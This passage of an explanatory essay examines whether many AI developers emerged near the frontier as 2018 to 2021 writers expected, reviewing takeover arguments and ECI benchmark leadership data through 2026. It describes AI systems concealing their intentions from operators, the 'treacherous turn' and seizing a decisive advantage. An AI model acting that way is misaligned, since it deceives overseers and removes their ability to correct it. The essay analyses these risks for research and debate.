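# Did many competing AI developers emerge as writers of 2018 to 2021 expected, and did that change misalignment risk?

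## What does "multipolar" mean, and which older story did it oppose?

In writing about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), a *multipolar* world is one in which several actors have similarly advanced AI. A *unipolar* world is one in which a single actor is far ahead of the others. The actors may be companies or governments, though some authors mean the AI systems themselves.

The distinction comes from a debate about whether AI more capable than people could permanently take control of the future from humanity. Some researchers fear this, and the best-known argument for their fear describes a unipolar world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument most fully in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had defended much of it in essays during the 2000s. Between 2018 and 2021, several writers in and near effective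 altruism, a movement that studies how money and careers can do the most good, re-examined the argument and expected many competing systems instead.

### The story of the single project

The older story begins in 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a machine able to raise its own intelligence would then find further improvements to make, and would soon far surpass human intelligence. He called this the "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues start from this idea in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

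In Bostrom's version, one project builds a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own architecture. It need not match a human at the outset. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) examine each premise of the argument, including why such a system would improve itself. The usual answer is that greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, so almost any system has a reason to seek it. However, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has speculated that every form of intelligence may run into a wall of growing complexity, and the philosopher David Chalmers has listed more ordinary obstacles, such as diminishing returns or a shortage of resources.

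If the obstacles do not appear and the improvement is fast, the project pulls away from its competitors. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, explains that what matters is the gap in capability between one project and the next, and that a faster takeoff (the climb from the seed to superintelligence) widens this gap. In the historical cases Bostrom looked at, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of their followers, so a leader could complete a very short takeoff before its followers began theirs. The gap also depends on other factors, such as how quickly ideas spread and whether a government seizes the winner's gains.

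A wide enough gap gives the project what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other strengths large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The holder might not use the advantage, though Bostrom thought a superintelligence more likely to do so than a human group. It is also hard to tell in practice whether anyone has such a lead. Readers of Grace's summary disagreed over whether the United States had one in 1945, when it had the first atomic bombs and no nuclear rival. One thought it could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and was unlikely to have collapsed over the loss of a few more cities.

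Bostrom held that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could have almost any final goal. He also held that most goals give a system reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, some of them harmful to people. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It is a nuisance in a chatbot of modest ability, but a misaligned system with a decisive strategic advantage would determine the future according to its own aims, and nobody could correct it afterwards. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, described a possible first-mover effect, in which the outcome for life from Earth depends mainly on whichever mind first reaches some key level of intelligence. He thought that such a mind might need only a short time to build molecular nanotechnology or some other fast means of acting on the physical world.

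So the number of projects at the start hardly matters in this story. Even if there are twenty, the first to get through the takeoff leaves the other nineteen with no further influence.

### Early disagreement

People contested the story long before 2018. The economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky about it on their shared blog from June to December 2008, and the collected exchange includes Yudkowsky's essays "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff". In a 2011 in-person debate, Yudkowsky argued that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had of theirs, and Hanson disagreed. Hanson (2011) reports in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it, a swing he thought probably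 proved little.

Much of their disagreement was about whether a single insight could have a very large effect. Hanson, who had worked as an AI researcher for nine years, says in a passage Grace quotes that he never saw one choice of architecture make a huge difference over other reasonable choices, and that getting many details right mattered more. If progress comes from many details, a project has trouble getting far ahead, because its competitors are working on the same details and can borrow what they lack.

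Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made an economic objection in a guest contribution to the same reading group. He wrote that new technologies normally spread, and that a small group with a better method still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined unless the method is good enough to make up for the difference in size. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everybody else, a jump he called conceivable but unlikely. One reader objected that the team might only need to overpower the world's armies, not outproduce the whole world. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. His figures are rough, but they are reason enough to expect anyone who predicts a decisive strategic advantage to explain why AI would behave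 unlike most earlier technologies.

Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, also reads Bostrom's case in the book as relying on a discontinuity, meaning a sudden jump in the capability of one system. Without the jump, it is hard to see how one system gets so far ahead of the rest, why people could not learn to align AI by trial and error, or why the first clear warning would be a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong. All three claims would then need new support, though they could still be true. Some people who worried about a jump thought it improbable but still worth preparing for.

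### Singletons, and what Bostrom wrote about many powers

Readers often confuse "unipolar" with another of Bostrom's terms, *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful AI, or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else.

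"Unipolar" and "multipolar" describe how capability is distributed, while "singleton" describes whether anyone can make and enforce decisions for the whole world. A singleton can therefore contain many independent agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal state does. It can also grow out of a multipolar world if the powers agree on common institutions. A unipolar world need not become a singleton, since the leader may decline to use its lead.

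Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would form eventually, and that a good one could stop arms races and prevent a single group from using a technological breakthrough against everyone else. But a civilisation under one authority has, as he put it, "all the eggs" in one basket. When one state among many adopts a ruinous policy, its people can leave and its neighbours can overtake it, but neither remedy exists under a bad singleton.

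Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also has a chapter on multipolar scenarios, in which no single agent takes over the world. Bostrom thought such a scenario could arise by itself or that people could bring it about deliberately for safety. It is harder to forecast than a takeover by a single agent, because one has to know how the agents will interact as well as what each of them is like. He worked through a case in which most people could end up badly off without anyone seizing power. In this case, cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, regulation is light and property rights are strong. Wages then fall to roughly the price of the substitutes, perhaps below what a person needs to live on, while the owners of capital collect all of the income. If new minds can draw on a common pool of resources, their numbers grow until the resources run short.

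Bostrom also doubted that a multipolar world would be safe merely because it had many AI systems. He has pointed out that competition among humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived alongside them.

### Why the number of actors matters

Even so, the number of actors matters to the older argument. If several developers have systems of similar strength and one system is misaligned, the others may be able to detect or resist it, so a single failure would not necessarily decide the overall outcome.

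The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein illustrate this with a thought experiment in which each new superintelligence has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. In a unipolar outcome, where one superintelligence defeats all the others, there is a ninety percent chance that the winner does not share those values. In a multipolar outcome with a large population of superintelligences, about ten percent of them will share them. People might then survive as partners in a coalition, much as small states do in international politics.

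If each system independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one out of *n* is aligned is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 10 percent for one system, about 65 percent for ten and more than 99 percent for fifty. One aligned system among fifty might not help much, so the argument depends on the share of systems that are aligned and on what they can do together.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the AIs are independent. Fifty copies of one model amount to a single draw because they share its flaws. People would also have to know which systems to trust. Yudkowsky described an easy scenario in which human institutions can reliably tell friendly AIs from unfriendly ones, give the friendly ones power that can be taken back, and so choose their allies. A multipolar world offers more possible allies but doesn't make them easier to identify. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add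 that a multipolar outcome, unlike a unipolar one, carries the danger of lasting conflict among the AIs, with humanity as a civilian casualty. They still tentatively judge multipolar outcomes safer on balance, but grant that a high enough chance of persistent conflict could reverse that judgment.

A commenter on Adamczewski's essay distinguished two gaps that matter for safety. A decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the most capable AI and the next most capable, which close rivals narrow. Christiano and Grace have both described a slower route to disaster, in which misaligned AIs spread through the economy and human values gradually lose their influence. That route depends on the gap between AIs and people, which close rivals do not narrow.

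The same split appears in the argument as Vold and Harris reconstruct it. Their first premise is that somebody could build an AI with a decisive advantage over all other forms of intelligence, including other AIs. Their second is that people may be unable to control an AI with a decisive advantage over *human* intelligence. They use "decisive advantage" more loosely than Bostrom does, to mean ability well above the human level. Evenly matched AIs would count against the first premise but not the second. For example, people could be unable to control any of ten equally capable AIs, even if none of the ten could dominate the others.

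### What "many" can count

A *model* is the program that results from training an AI on data, and its *parameters* are the numbers that the training sets. The *frontier* is the best capability shown by any model released by a given date. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Most companies instead keep the parameters on their own computers and sell access.

"Many" can refer to AI systems, the developers that build them, the states whose laws those developers work under, or the people and bodies with final control over what the systems do. These numbers can differ widely. If one company runs 5,000 copies of a single model for its own purposes, there are 5,000 running systems but only one developer. The table adds three more hypothetical cases.

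| Arrangement | Running systems | Developers | States | Bodies with final control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company runs 5,000 copies of its model for itself | 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The company leases the copies to 200 firms but can switch them off | 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 1, with 200 users below it |
| The company releases the parameters and 1,000 groups each run five copies | 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
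| One government takes command of four developers, each running 1,250 copies | 5,000 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Grace drew a similar distinction in 2014. She noted that all the instances of one AI could together outperform the rest of humanity and still hold no decisive strategic advantage, because different parties might control them and the AI would then not act as a unit. She called this the usual outcome for new technologies. Bostrom distinguished the size of the group that builds an AI from the size of the group that controls it.

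What to count depends on the danger. For the danger that a small group of people will capture the future, the relevant count is the number of bodies with final control. The number of independently built models matters more if the worry is that one hidden flaw will cause failures everywhere at once, and it may be smaller than the number of developers if they copy from one another. The number of states matters most for treaties and war. Most claims that AI "became multipolar" are about developers, which are the easiest to count because they publish their models under their own names. But a long list of developers is only indirect evidence about control or shared flaws.

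The dispute between the older story and its critics raises two questions about the years since 2018. Did many actors emerge near the frontier, and in which of these senses? If they did, did their presence lower the risk from misaligned AI, or did it mainly change how things could go wrong?

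## What exactly did the writers of 2018 to 2021 expect?

In the reappraisals of 2018 to 2021, most writers doubted that one AI system would suddenly leap past all the others, but they rarely said how many developers there would be. Doubting a sudden leap doesn't imply expecting many developers, since one company can improve its systems gradually for years and still have no close competitor. Much of the "multipolar prediction", that many companies would build advanced AI side by side, is inferred from these doubts.

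### Doubts about a sudden jump

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, raised such doubts at an effective altruism conference in London. His talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel 2018), was about how much of the movement's effort should go to AI. He accepted that AI would very likely be among the most transformative technologies, but pointed out that people cannot always steer such technologies. He gave the example of an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well, but could hardly have done anything that would matter today.

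Garfinkel then examined three more specific worries: that competition over AI could lead to war between great powers, that people might lock in bad decisions for centuries, and that AI systems might cause disastrous accidents. His remarks on accidents bear most directly on the number of systems, since they addressed the older story in which a single system outclasses all others after a massive jump in capability. He thought it "really not clear" that anyone should expect such jumps, and he referred his audience to the writing of Katja Grace and Paul Christiano.

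He also objected that in the story, a system becomes generally capable before it receives its goal. In machine learning (the training of systems on data), developers usually supply a goal or feedback first, and this guides the system as it becomes more capable. Developers had also trained systems to do things that nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces or flying a helicopter, so he thought it was unclear why human preferences should be uniquely hard to convey.

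Garfinkel was judging how well other people had argued for a single-system catastrophe, not making a forecast about companies. He could find their arguments weak without believing the opposite of their conclusion. He came closest to a forecast about companies when discussing war, where the worry starts from the premise that countries will compete for the economic and military benefits of AI, as he thought they already did to some extent. He also said that he was not a technical researcher, that none of his objections was decisive, and that he was fairly optimistic about AI safety as a field to work in.

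Garfinkel put the alternatives more sharply in an interview for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) released the interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, in July 2020, but Garfinkel later mentioned that he had recorded it about a year earlier, so it belongs with the texts of 2019. He described two ways that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, might arrive. In the "brain in a box" picture, AI stays fairly narrow until one project produces a fully general system, and nothing else in the world resembles it. In the "smooth expansion" picture, AI systems gradually become more capable and take on a wider range of tasks, so the first fully general system appears among other very capable ones.

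Smooth expansion makes the classic takeover harder to imagine, because other systems would be nearly as capable as the new one. But it doesn't imply that there would be many competing developers, since one company could own all of those systems.

History gives some support to the expectation of smooth progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the base rate of large technological jumps low. It excludes cases in which a kind of technology exists for the first time, since every such technology has to go from nothing to something once. So someone who thinks AGI will be a new kind of technology, rather than an extension of an existing trend, can accept the low base rate and still expect a jump.

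### Gradual progress with an unknown number of developers

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave the most exact version of the gradual view. He contrasted a breakthrough within a small group ("fast takeoff") with a continuous acceleration across the broader economy or a large firm ("slow takeoff"), and expected the slow kind. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, says Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate from Robin Hanson, who had expected AI to begin with human brains uploaded into computers.

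Christiano defined takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, a test he repeated in a companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*. Even "slow" takeoff is extremely fast by this definition, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. At 3 percent a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Christiano expected AI powerful enough for 50 percent annual growth to arrive years before AI powerful enough for 100 percent.

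He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI before anybody builds extremely powerful AI. The slightly worse AI would provide almost as much growth and military capability as the extremely powerful AI, so it would already have transformed the world by the time the latter arrived. He associated a decisive strategic advantage with the fast scenario, in which the weaker systems have little effect and whoever builds AGI gets the advantage.

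This argument about the order in which systems arrive does not settle who owns them. The slightly worse AI could be the same company's previous model, and Christiano's description of slow takeoff allows the acceleration to happen inside one large firm. A reader of his post pointed out that someone could expect gradual acceleration and still think the leading project will stay ahead, because big AI projects benefit from their size. The reader also asked whether to measure a lead in calendar time or in doublings of the economy. Six months is about 2 percent of a doubling when the economy grows 3 percent a year, but half a doubling once it doubles every year. Christiano agreed that people should separate these questions.

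He was also not very confident in the view. In later discussion he put the probability of fast takeoff, by his own test, at about 30 percent, and that of the more abrupt scenario Yudkowsky imagined at perhaps 10 to 20 percent.

Yudkowsky responded to the essay passage by passage in an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He agreed that weaker precursors nearly always exist but denied that they must have nearly as much effect. He pointed out that the first nuclear reactor to reach a self-sustaining reaction was almost there an hour earlier. He also asked which earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. In his example closest to AI safety, a system that could hide 95 percent of what its actions meant would wait because its operators might catch it, while a system that was confident of hiding everything would act.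 Behaviour would then change suddenly even though technical ability might rise smoothly.

The two men also disagreed about what human evolution implies for AI. Humans became far more capable than chimpanzees within a few million years, which looks like a precedent for a sudden jump in AI ability. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, while developers do try to make AI useful, so AI's usefulness should improve more evenly. Yudkowsky answered that the human case still shows how a small design change can produce gains across a very wide range of abilities. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, also criticised Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, but he called the arguments speculative and said that writing the post had moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

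Yudkowsky's view is hard to test because he expected economic growth to stay near its trend until the world ended abruptly. Many capable models and rival companies are compatible with this view, because he thought one of them could still cross a threshold before the rest. Counting developers can show whether the gradualists described the years before AGI correctly, but it cannot rule out a later threshold.

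### Many services and perhaps one owner

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at FHI, came closest to describing a world full of AI systems. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) collects papers he had circulated between 2016 and 2018. He objected to treating advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals and proposed thinking of it as a growing set of services, such as translation, image recognition or engineering design, that each do a bounded task. Together, these services could eventually cover everything people want done, including developing new services. He called this *comprehensive AI services*.

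Drexler argued that an intelligence explosion could happen without any AI system rewriting itself. He expected advances in AI to gradually automate all human tasks, including AI research. Progress could then accelerate as AI tools helped build better ones, and the systems that improve the tools need not be the ones that translate documents or design aircraft. Agents that modify themselves might still appear, but the world would already have very capable AI services by then.

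He wrote explicitly that new AI systems will emerge alongside diverse systems at a similar level. He also expected the capacity for AI research to be spread widely, beyond any one "box", which is the closest these texts come to forecasting several developers. But he was equally explicit that his model is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation, so a single company might own every service. He added that accelerating progress could concentrate capabilities strongly, and that AI could give somebody a decisive strategic advantage.

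Drexler thought this world would be safer because services can compete with and check one another, people can easily disrupt collusion between AI systems, and a society that prepares its defences before dangerous agents appear could contain them. These reasons apply to bounded, separate systems, whoever owns them. They apply less to a world in which ten companies each build one powerful general agent. Drexler also intended his model partly as a recommendation, so a departure from it would not simply be a failed forecast.

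Drexler did not think services would make AI safe overall. They could help people to build dangerous agents, empower bad actors, and disrupt or addict their users. In his preface he wrote that the problem of what AI systems might choose to do looked relatively tractable, which left the question of what humans might choose to do with them. In 2023 he wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but that large language models (AI systems trained mainly on text) had shown how one general technology can supply many different services.

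### Dangers that do not need a jump

Tom Adamczewski's essay, written at FHI in February 2019, mostly lays out other people's arguments. He says that Bostrom's scenario of a single winner depends on a sudden jump in AI capabilities, but he doesn't estimate how likely gradual progress is or how many companies there would be if progress were gradual.

Adamczewski then asked which dangers remain without the jump. One is that humans could slowly lose influence to misaligned systems, as Christiano and Grace had described. He discussed three others that have nothing to do with misalignment: people could misuse AI, AI could make war between great powers more likely, and competition could erode what people value. The arguments for these three were less detailed than Bostrom's, and Adamczewski thought the harms would rarely be large enough to threaten humanity's whole future. Allan Dafoe and Andrew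 Critch were among those who saw danger in competition itself.

He also wondered why people could not correct misalignment early in a gradual takeoff, while AI systems were still weak. A reader answered that noticing misalignment would not make it easy to fix, and that people might keep using a misaligned system because it was "aligned enough" to be useful. Gradual progress gives people more chances to learn about misalignment, but they must also be able and willing to fix it.

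Garfinkel had warned in his talk about "justification drift". If a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change, the interest may have come before the reasons. Adamczewski documented a change of this kind, but the change alone does not show that the newer reasons are bad, since better arguments can also replace worse ones. He asked researchers to say which arguments actually moved them.

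### What researchers thought in August 2020

Three researchers put almost exactly that request to the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. They asked each respondent to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly human extinction or a permanent loss of most of the future's value, and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause:

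- "Superintelligence", in which a single AI system hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world;
- influence-seeking, in which training accidentally gives many AIs a drive for influence and they later fail catastrophically, as in part 2 of Christiano's essay "What failure looks like";
- easy-to-measure goals, in which AIs pursue what people can measure instead of what they want, as in part 1 of the same essay;
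- a war between humans that developments in AI make worse;
- deliberate misuse of AI.

Respondents could also assign probability to other scenarios. The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other" was 20 percent. The means were 15 to 18 percent for the five and 25 percent for "other". None of the five stood out, including the single-system takeover that had received most of the earlier attention. The median total for the first three scenarios, in which misaligned AI takes control, was 50 percent. This is more than the sum of their three medians, which is possible because medians need not add up.

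Respondents disagreed strongly, even though the medians were similar. At least one person gave each scenario a probability of 70 percent or more, while 64 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or less to at least three scenarios. For the single-system takeover, a quarter of the answers were at or below 5 percent and a quarter were at or above 20 percent. The answers differed from their mean by 13 percentage points on average. That figure would have been about 28 if the respondents had split evenly into six groups, each certain of a different cause. Clarke and colleagues also asked respondents to rate their confidence from 0 to 6, and the median answer was 2.

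Sixty-nine percent of respondents had lowered their probability for the single-system takeover since their first year in the field, which is the closest finding to a shift toward expecting a multipolar outcome. Clarke and colleagues caution that respondents may have come to think some other disaster would happen first, without doubting a fast takeoff.

The answers also cannot serve as a forecast of how many developers there would be, because respondents had to assume a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher gives a 90 percent chance to a world of many developers with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, and a 10 percent chance to a world with one dominant project and a 20 percent risk. The many-developer world contributes 0.9 percentage points of risk and the single project contributes 2, so about 69 percent of the total risk comes from the single project, even though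 the researcher expects many developers. The survey questions also leave out how many companies would build the AIs in any scenario.

Clarke and colleagues also acknowledged that their definition of an AI catastrophe technically covered cases in which better AI would have prevented an unrelated disaster, such as a nuclear war in 2050. At least one respondent was unsure whether to include these. They had trouble keeping the scenarios mutually exclusive, and they regretted calling the single-system takeover "Superintelligence", because Bostrom's book of that name contains many scenarios. They published only an abbreviated version of the results, said they would do many things differently a second time, and advised readers to treat the findings with caution.

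*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (Alexander, 2021) reports some of the unpublished results. The median respondent put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 percent, rising to about 25 percent without a directed effort to prevent one. Individual answers ranged from 0.1 to 100 percent. Respondents were slightly more likely to worry about the scenarios closest to their own work, with people in policy more concerned about war and misuse. All of them already worked on the dangers of AI, so their answers reflect opinion in that small field, not among AI researchers generally.

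### Five claims to check

The multipolar expectation combines five claims that these writers held to very different degrees. Later events can support one claim and count against another.

1. **Many capable AI systems will exist before or alongside the first fully general one.** Drexler held this most firmly, since his whole model depends on it. Christiano thought gradual progress through weaker but powerful systems likely, at roughly 70 percent by his own test. Garfinkel described the possibility and criticised others for neglecting it, but attached no probability to it.

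2. **Several developers will be close together at the frontier.** None of these writers gave a number of companies or a distance between them. Drexler expected research capacity to be widely spread and then said that his model would also fit strong centralisation. Garfinkel reported the premise that countries would compete. Anyone who credits the others with this claim is mostly inferring it from their doubts about a jump.

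3. **No developer will gain a decisive lead.** Christiano and Adamczewski both tied a decisive strategic advantage to a sudden jump, so their doubts about the jump carry over to the lead. Neither ruled it out, and Drexler said outright that AI could provide such an advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even a gradual takeoff could produce one, although Kokotajlo, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, conceded that a key step in his original argument was flawed.

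4. **The risk from misaligned AI will be lower as a result.** Drexler gave the most direct support, but he relied on bounded services that check one another more than on a number of rival companies. Garfinkel found the published case for catastrophe weaker than its reputation, which is a judgment about arguments and not about the effect of having many developers. When a reader objected to Christiano that aligned systems in a slow takeoff would have to compete with misaligned ones, he agreed that neither kind of takeoff is strictly easier to survive.

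5. **The risk will take a different form.** This had the widest support. Christiano, Drexler and Adamczewski all described dangers that need no single dominant system, and Garfinkel took the possibility of AI-driven conflict seriously. The median respondent to Clarke and colleagues still gave half of the probability to misaligned AI taking control. The writers were surer that other routes to disaster existed than they were about how likely any of them was.

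## How many developers are near the frontier, and how should they be counted?

The writers of 2018 to 2021 left open how many developers there would be and how far apart they would be. Anyone checking their expectation therefore has to choose a measure of capability and decide how far behind the frontier a developer can fall and still count as near it. On one widely used index, anywhere from two to ten developers could count as near the frontier in June 2026, depending on the cutoff.

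### Many projects, few of them large

Many AI projects existed before most of the present rivalry began. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 2020) found 72 active projects in 37 countries. Most were small, and only a few, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, had large resources. A count of groups trying to build AGI doesn't show how many of them could build the best system of the day.

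Cottier (2022), in *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models*, studied how other developers caught up with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in May 2020. DeepMind had trained a comparable model, Gopher, by the end of that year, but did not publish it until December 2021. Meta built OPT-175B to match GPT-3 and offered its parameters to researchers in May 2022. The delay was therefore about seven months measured by training, nineteen months by publication, or two years by access. The counts below use released models only, though what companies hold back matters more for whether a short lead could become decisive.

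### One scale for many tests

Researchers compare models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A single benchmark is useful for a few years at most, because the best models eventually get nearly everything right and their scores become too similar to rank them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which draws on statistics examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

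Each model has one number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links them to the share of full marks that a model should get:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope determines how fast the score rises with capability. In Epoch's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model at 150 should score 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI. Going from 20 to 80 percent takes (2 ln 4)/α capability points, where α is the slope, or about 35 points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark is good at separating models of similar strength, but only over a narrow range of capability.

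Epoch estimates all of these numbers together from models' benchmark scores. Not every model has to be tested on every benchmark, because an old model can be compared with the latest through an intermediate model that shares some benchmarks with each. Epoch doesn't use a model's release date, its developer or the computing power behind it. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near 0 or 100 percent reveal little.

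The formula uses only the difference between *C* and *D*, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, it makes no sense to call a model at 165 ten percent better than one at 150, but differences in points are meaningful. When it launched the index, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the research group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

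The index has the weaknesses of the tests it combines. Developers can train their models towards particular benchmarks and choose which results to publish. To limit the effect of selective publication, Epoch runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards. A highly specialised model can score badly even if it is excellent in its own field. Scores also move slightly whenever Epoch adds data and refits its statistical model, so a gap of a few tenths of a point between two developers means little. In 2026 Epoch changed the method to one that gives better-founded estimates of uncertainty, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

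### Points behind and months behind

Subtracting one score from another gives the gap in points. A gap in months is easier to picture, but there are at least three ways to calculate it, and they can give very different results.

Google's distance from the frontier depends on how it is measured. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 155.1 when Google released it on 19 February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had passed that level two weeks earlier, so Google's *lag*, the time between the frontier reaching a level and a follower reaching it, was half a month. By mid-June the frontier had advanced, but Google had released nothing with a higher score, so its best model was at a level the frontier had passed 4.3 months earlier. The half month measures how fast Google caught up, and the 4.3 months measure how old its best public capability had become.

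The remaining method converts a gap in points into time, using the frontier's average rate of improvement. Epoch AI estimates that rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. A 7-point gap therefore equals six months at the newer rate and fourteen months at the older one, so gaps of the same size in 2023 and 2026 represent different amounts of time. Epoch AI had earlier dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated that the rate rose by 90 percent.

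Converting a point gap into months also assumes that the frontier rises smoothly, but it rises in steps, with each new release. For example, Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026, yet at 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would convert to almost seven months. One likely reason for the mismatch is that followers also release models in steps. If the lag is measured only on the days when a follower releases a model, but the point gap is averaged over every day, the point gap also includes the weeks when the leader has a new model and the follower doesn't.

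### Who has led since 2023

OpenAI's GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, held the highest ECI score for 352 days. Epoch AI counts 17 later leading models up to June 2026, which held the top score for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. Epoch does not score models from before 2023, so an earlier model may have led for longer than GPT-4, although Epoch's provisional estimates make this unlikely.

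Many of the 17 models that took the lead replaced a model from the same company, so the lead changed companies far fewer times. The table below is calculated from Epoch's scores and release dates.

| Lead passed to | Date | With | Days before another company led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
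| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 194 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | o3 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | at least 187 |

That makes eight changes in a little over two years, or ten counting Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That model came out on 5 February 2026, the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex, and scored 0.3 points lower. Epoch probably counts it, since the other scores and dates yield only 16 leaders.

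Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear in the table. From the day Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 until 16 June 2026, OpenAI led on about 80 percent of days, Anthropic on 15 percent and Google on 5 percent. The lead changed 17 times, but for most of the period OpenAI was replacing its own models, and a competitor occasionally led for a few weeks.

Epoch counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by one point, although the 90 percent interval around GPT-4's score ran from 121 to 133. Epoch acknowledges that counting only clear wins would make several of the leads moderately longer. By that count, GPT-4's lead may have lasted more than a year.

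GPT-4's year in the lead also shows that the length of a lead is a poor guide to its size. Anthropic's Claude 2, released in July 2023, scored 6.5 points below GPT-4. In June 2026, when the lead was supposedly changing every seven weeks, Google's best model was 6.2 points behind OpenAI's. The two gaps were about the same size, but the frontier now advances that far in less than half the time.

No other developer has held the record. xAI, Elon Musk's company, came close in July 2025, when Grok 4 equalled the score that OpenAI's o3 had reached twelve weeks earlier, but by then OpenAI had moved ahead with o3-pro.

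Anthropic has retaken the lead since June. In September, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with a score of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had then scored 174, higher than the trend before Astra would have predicted. Fable 5.2's 8-point lead over Astra is larger than the gap between Claude 2 and GPT-4. If 5 points still meant a doubling of the time horizon, 8 points would mean tasks about three times as long.

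The overall score also doesn't show that different models lead in different fields. In September, Astra held the record on mathematics benchmarks, with 170, but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

### The count in June 2026

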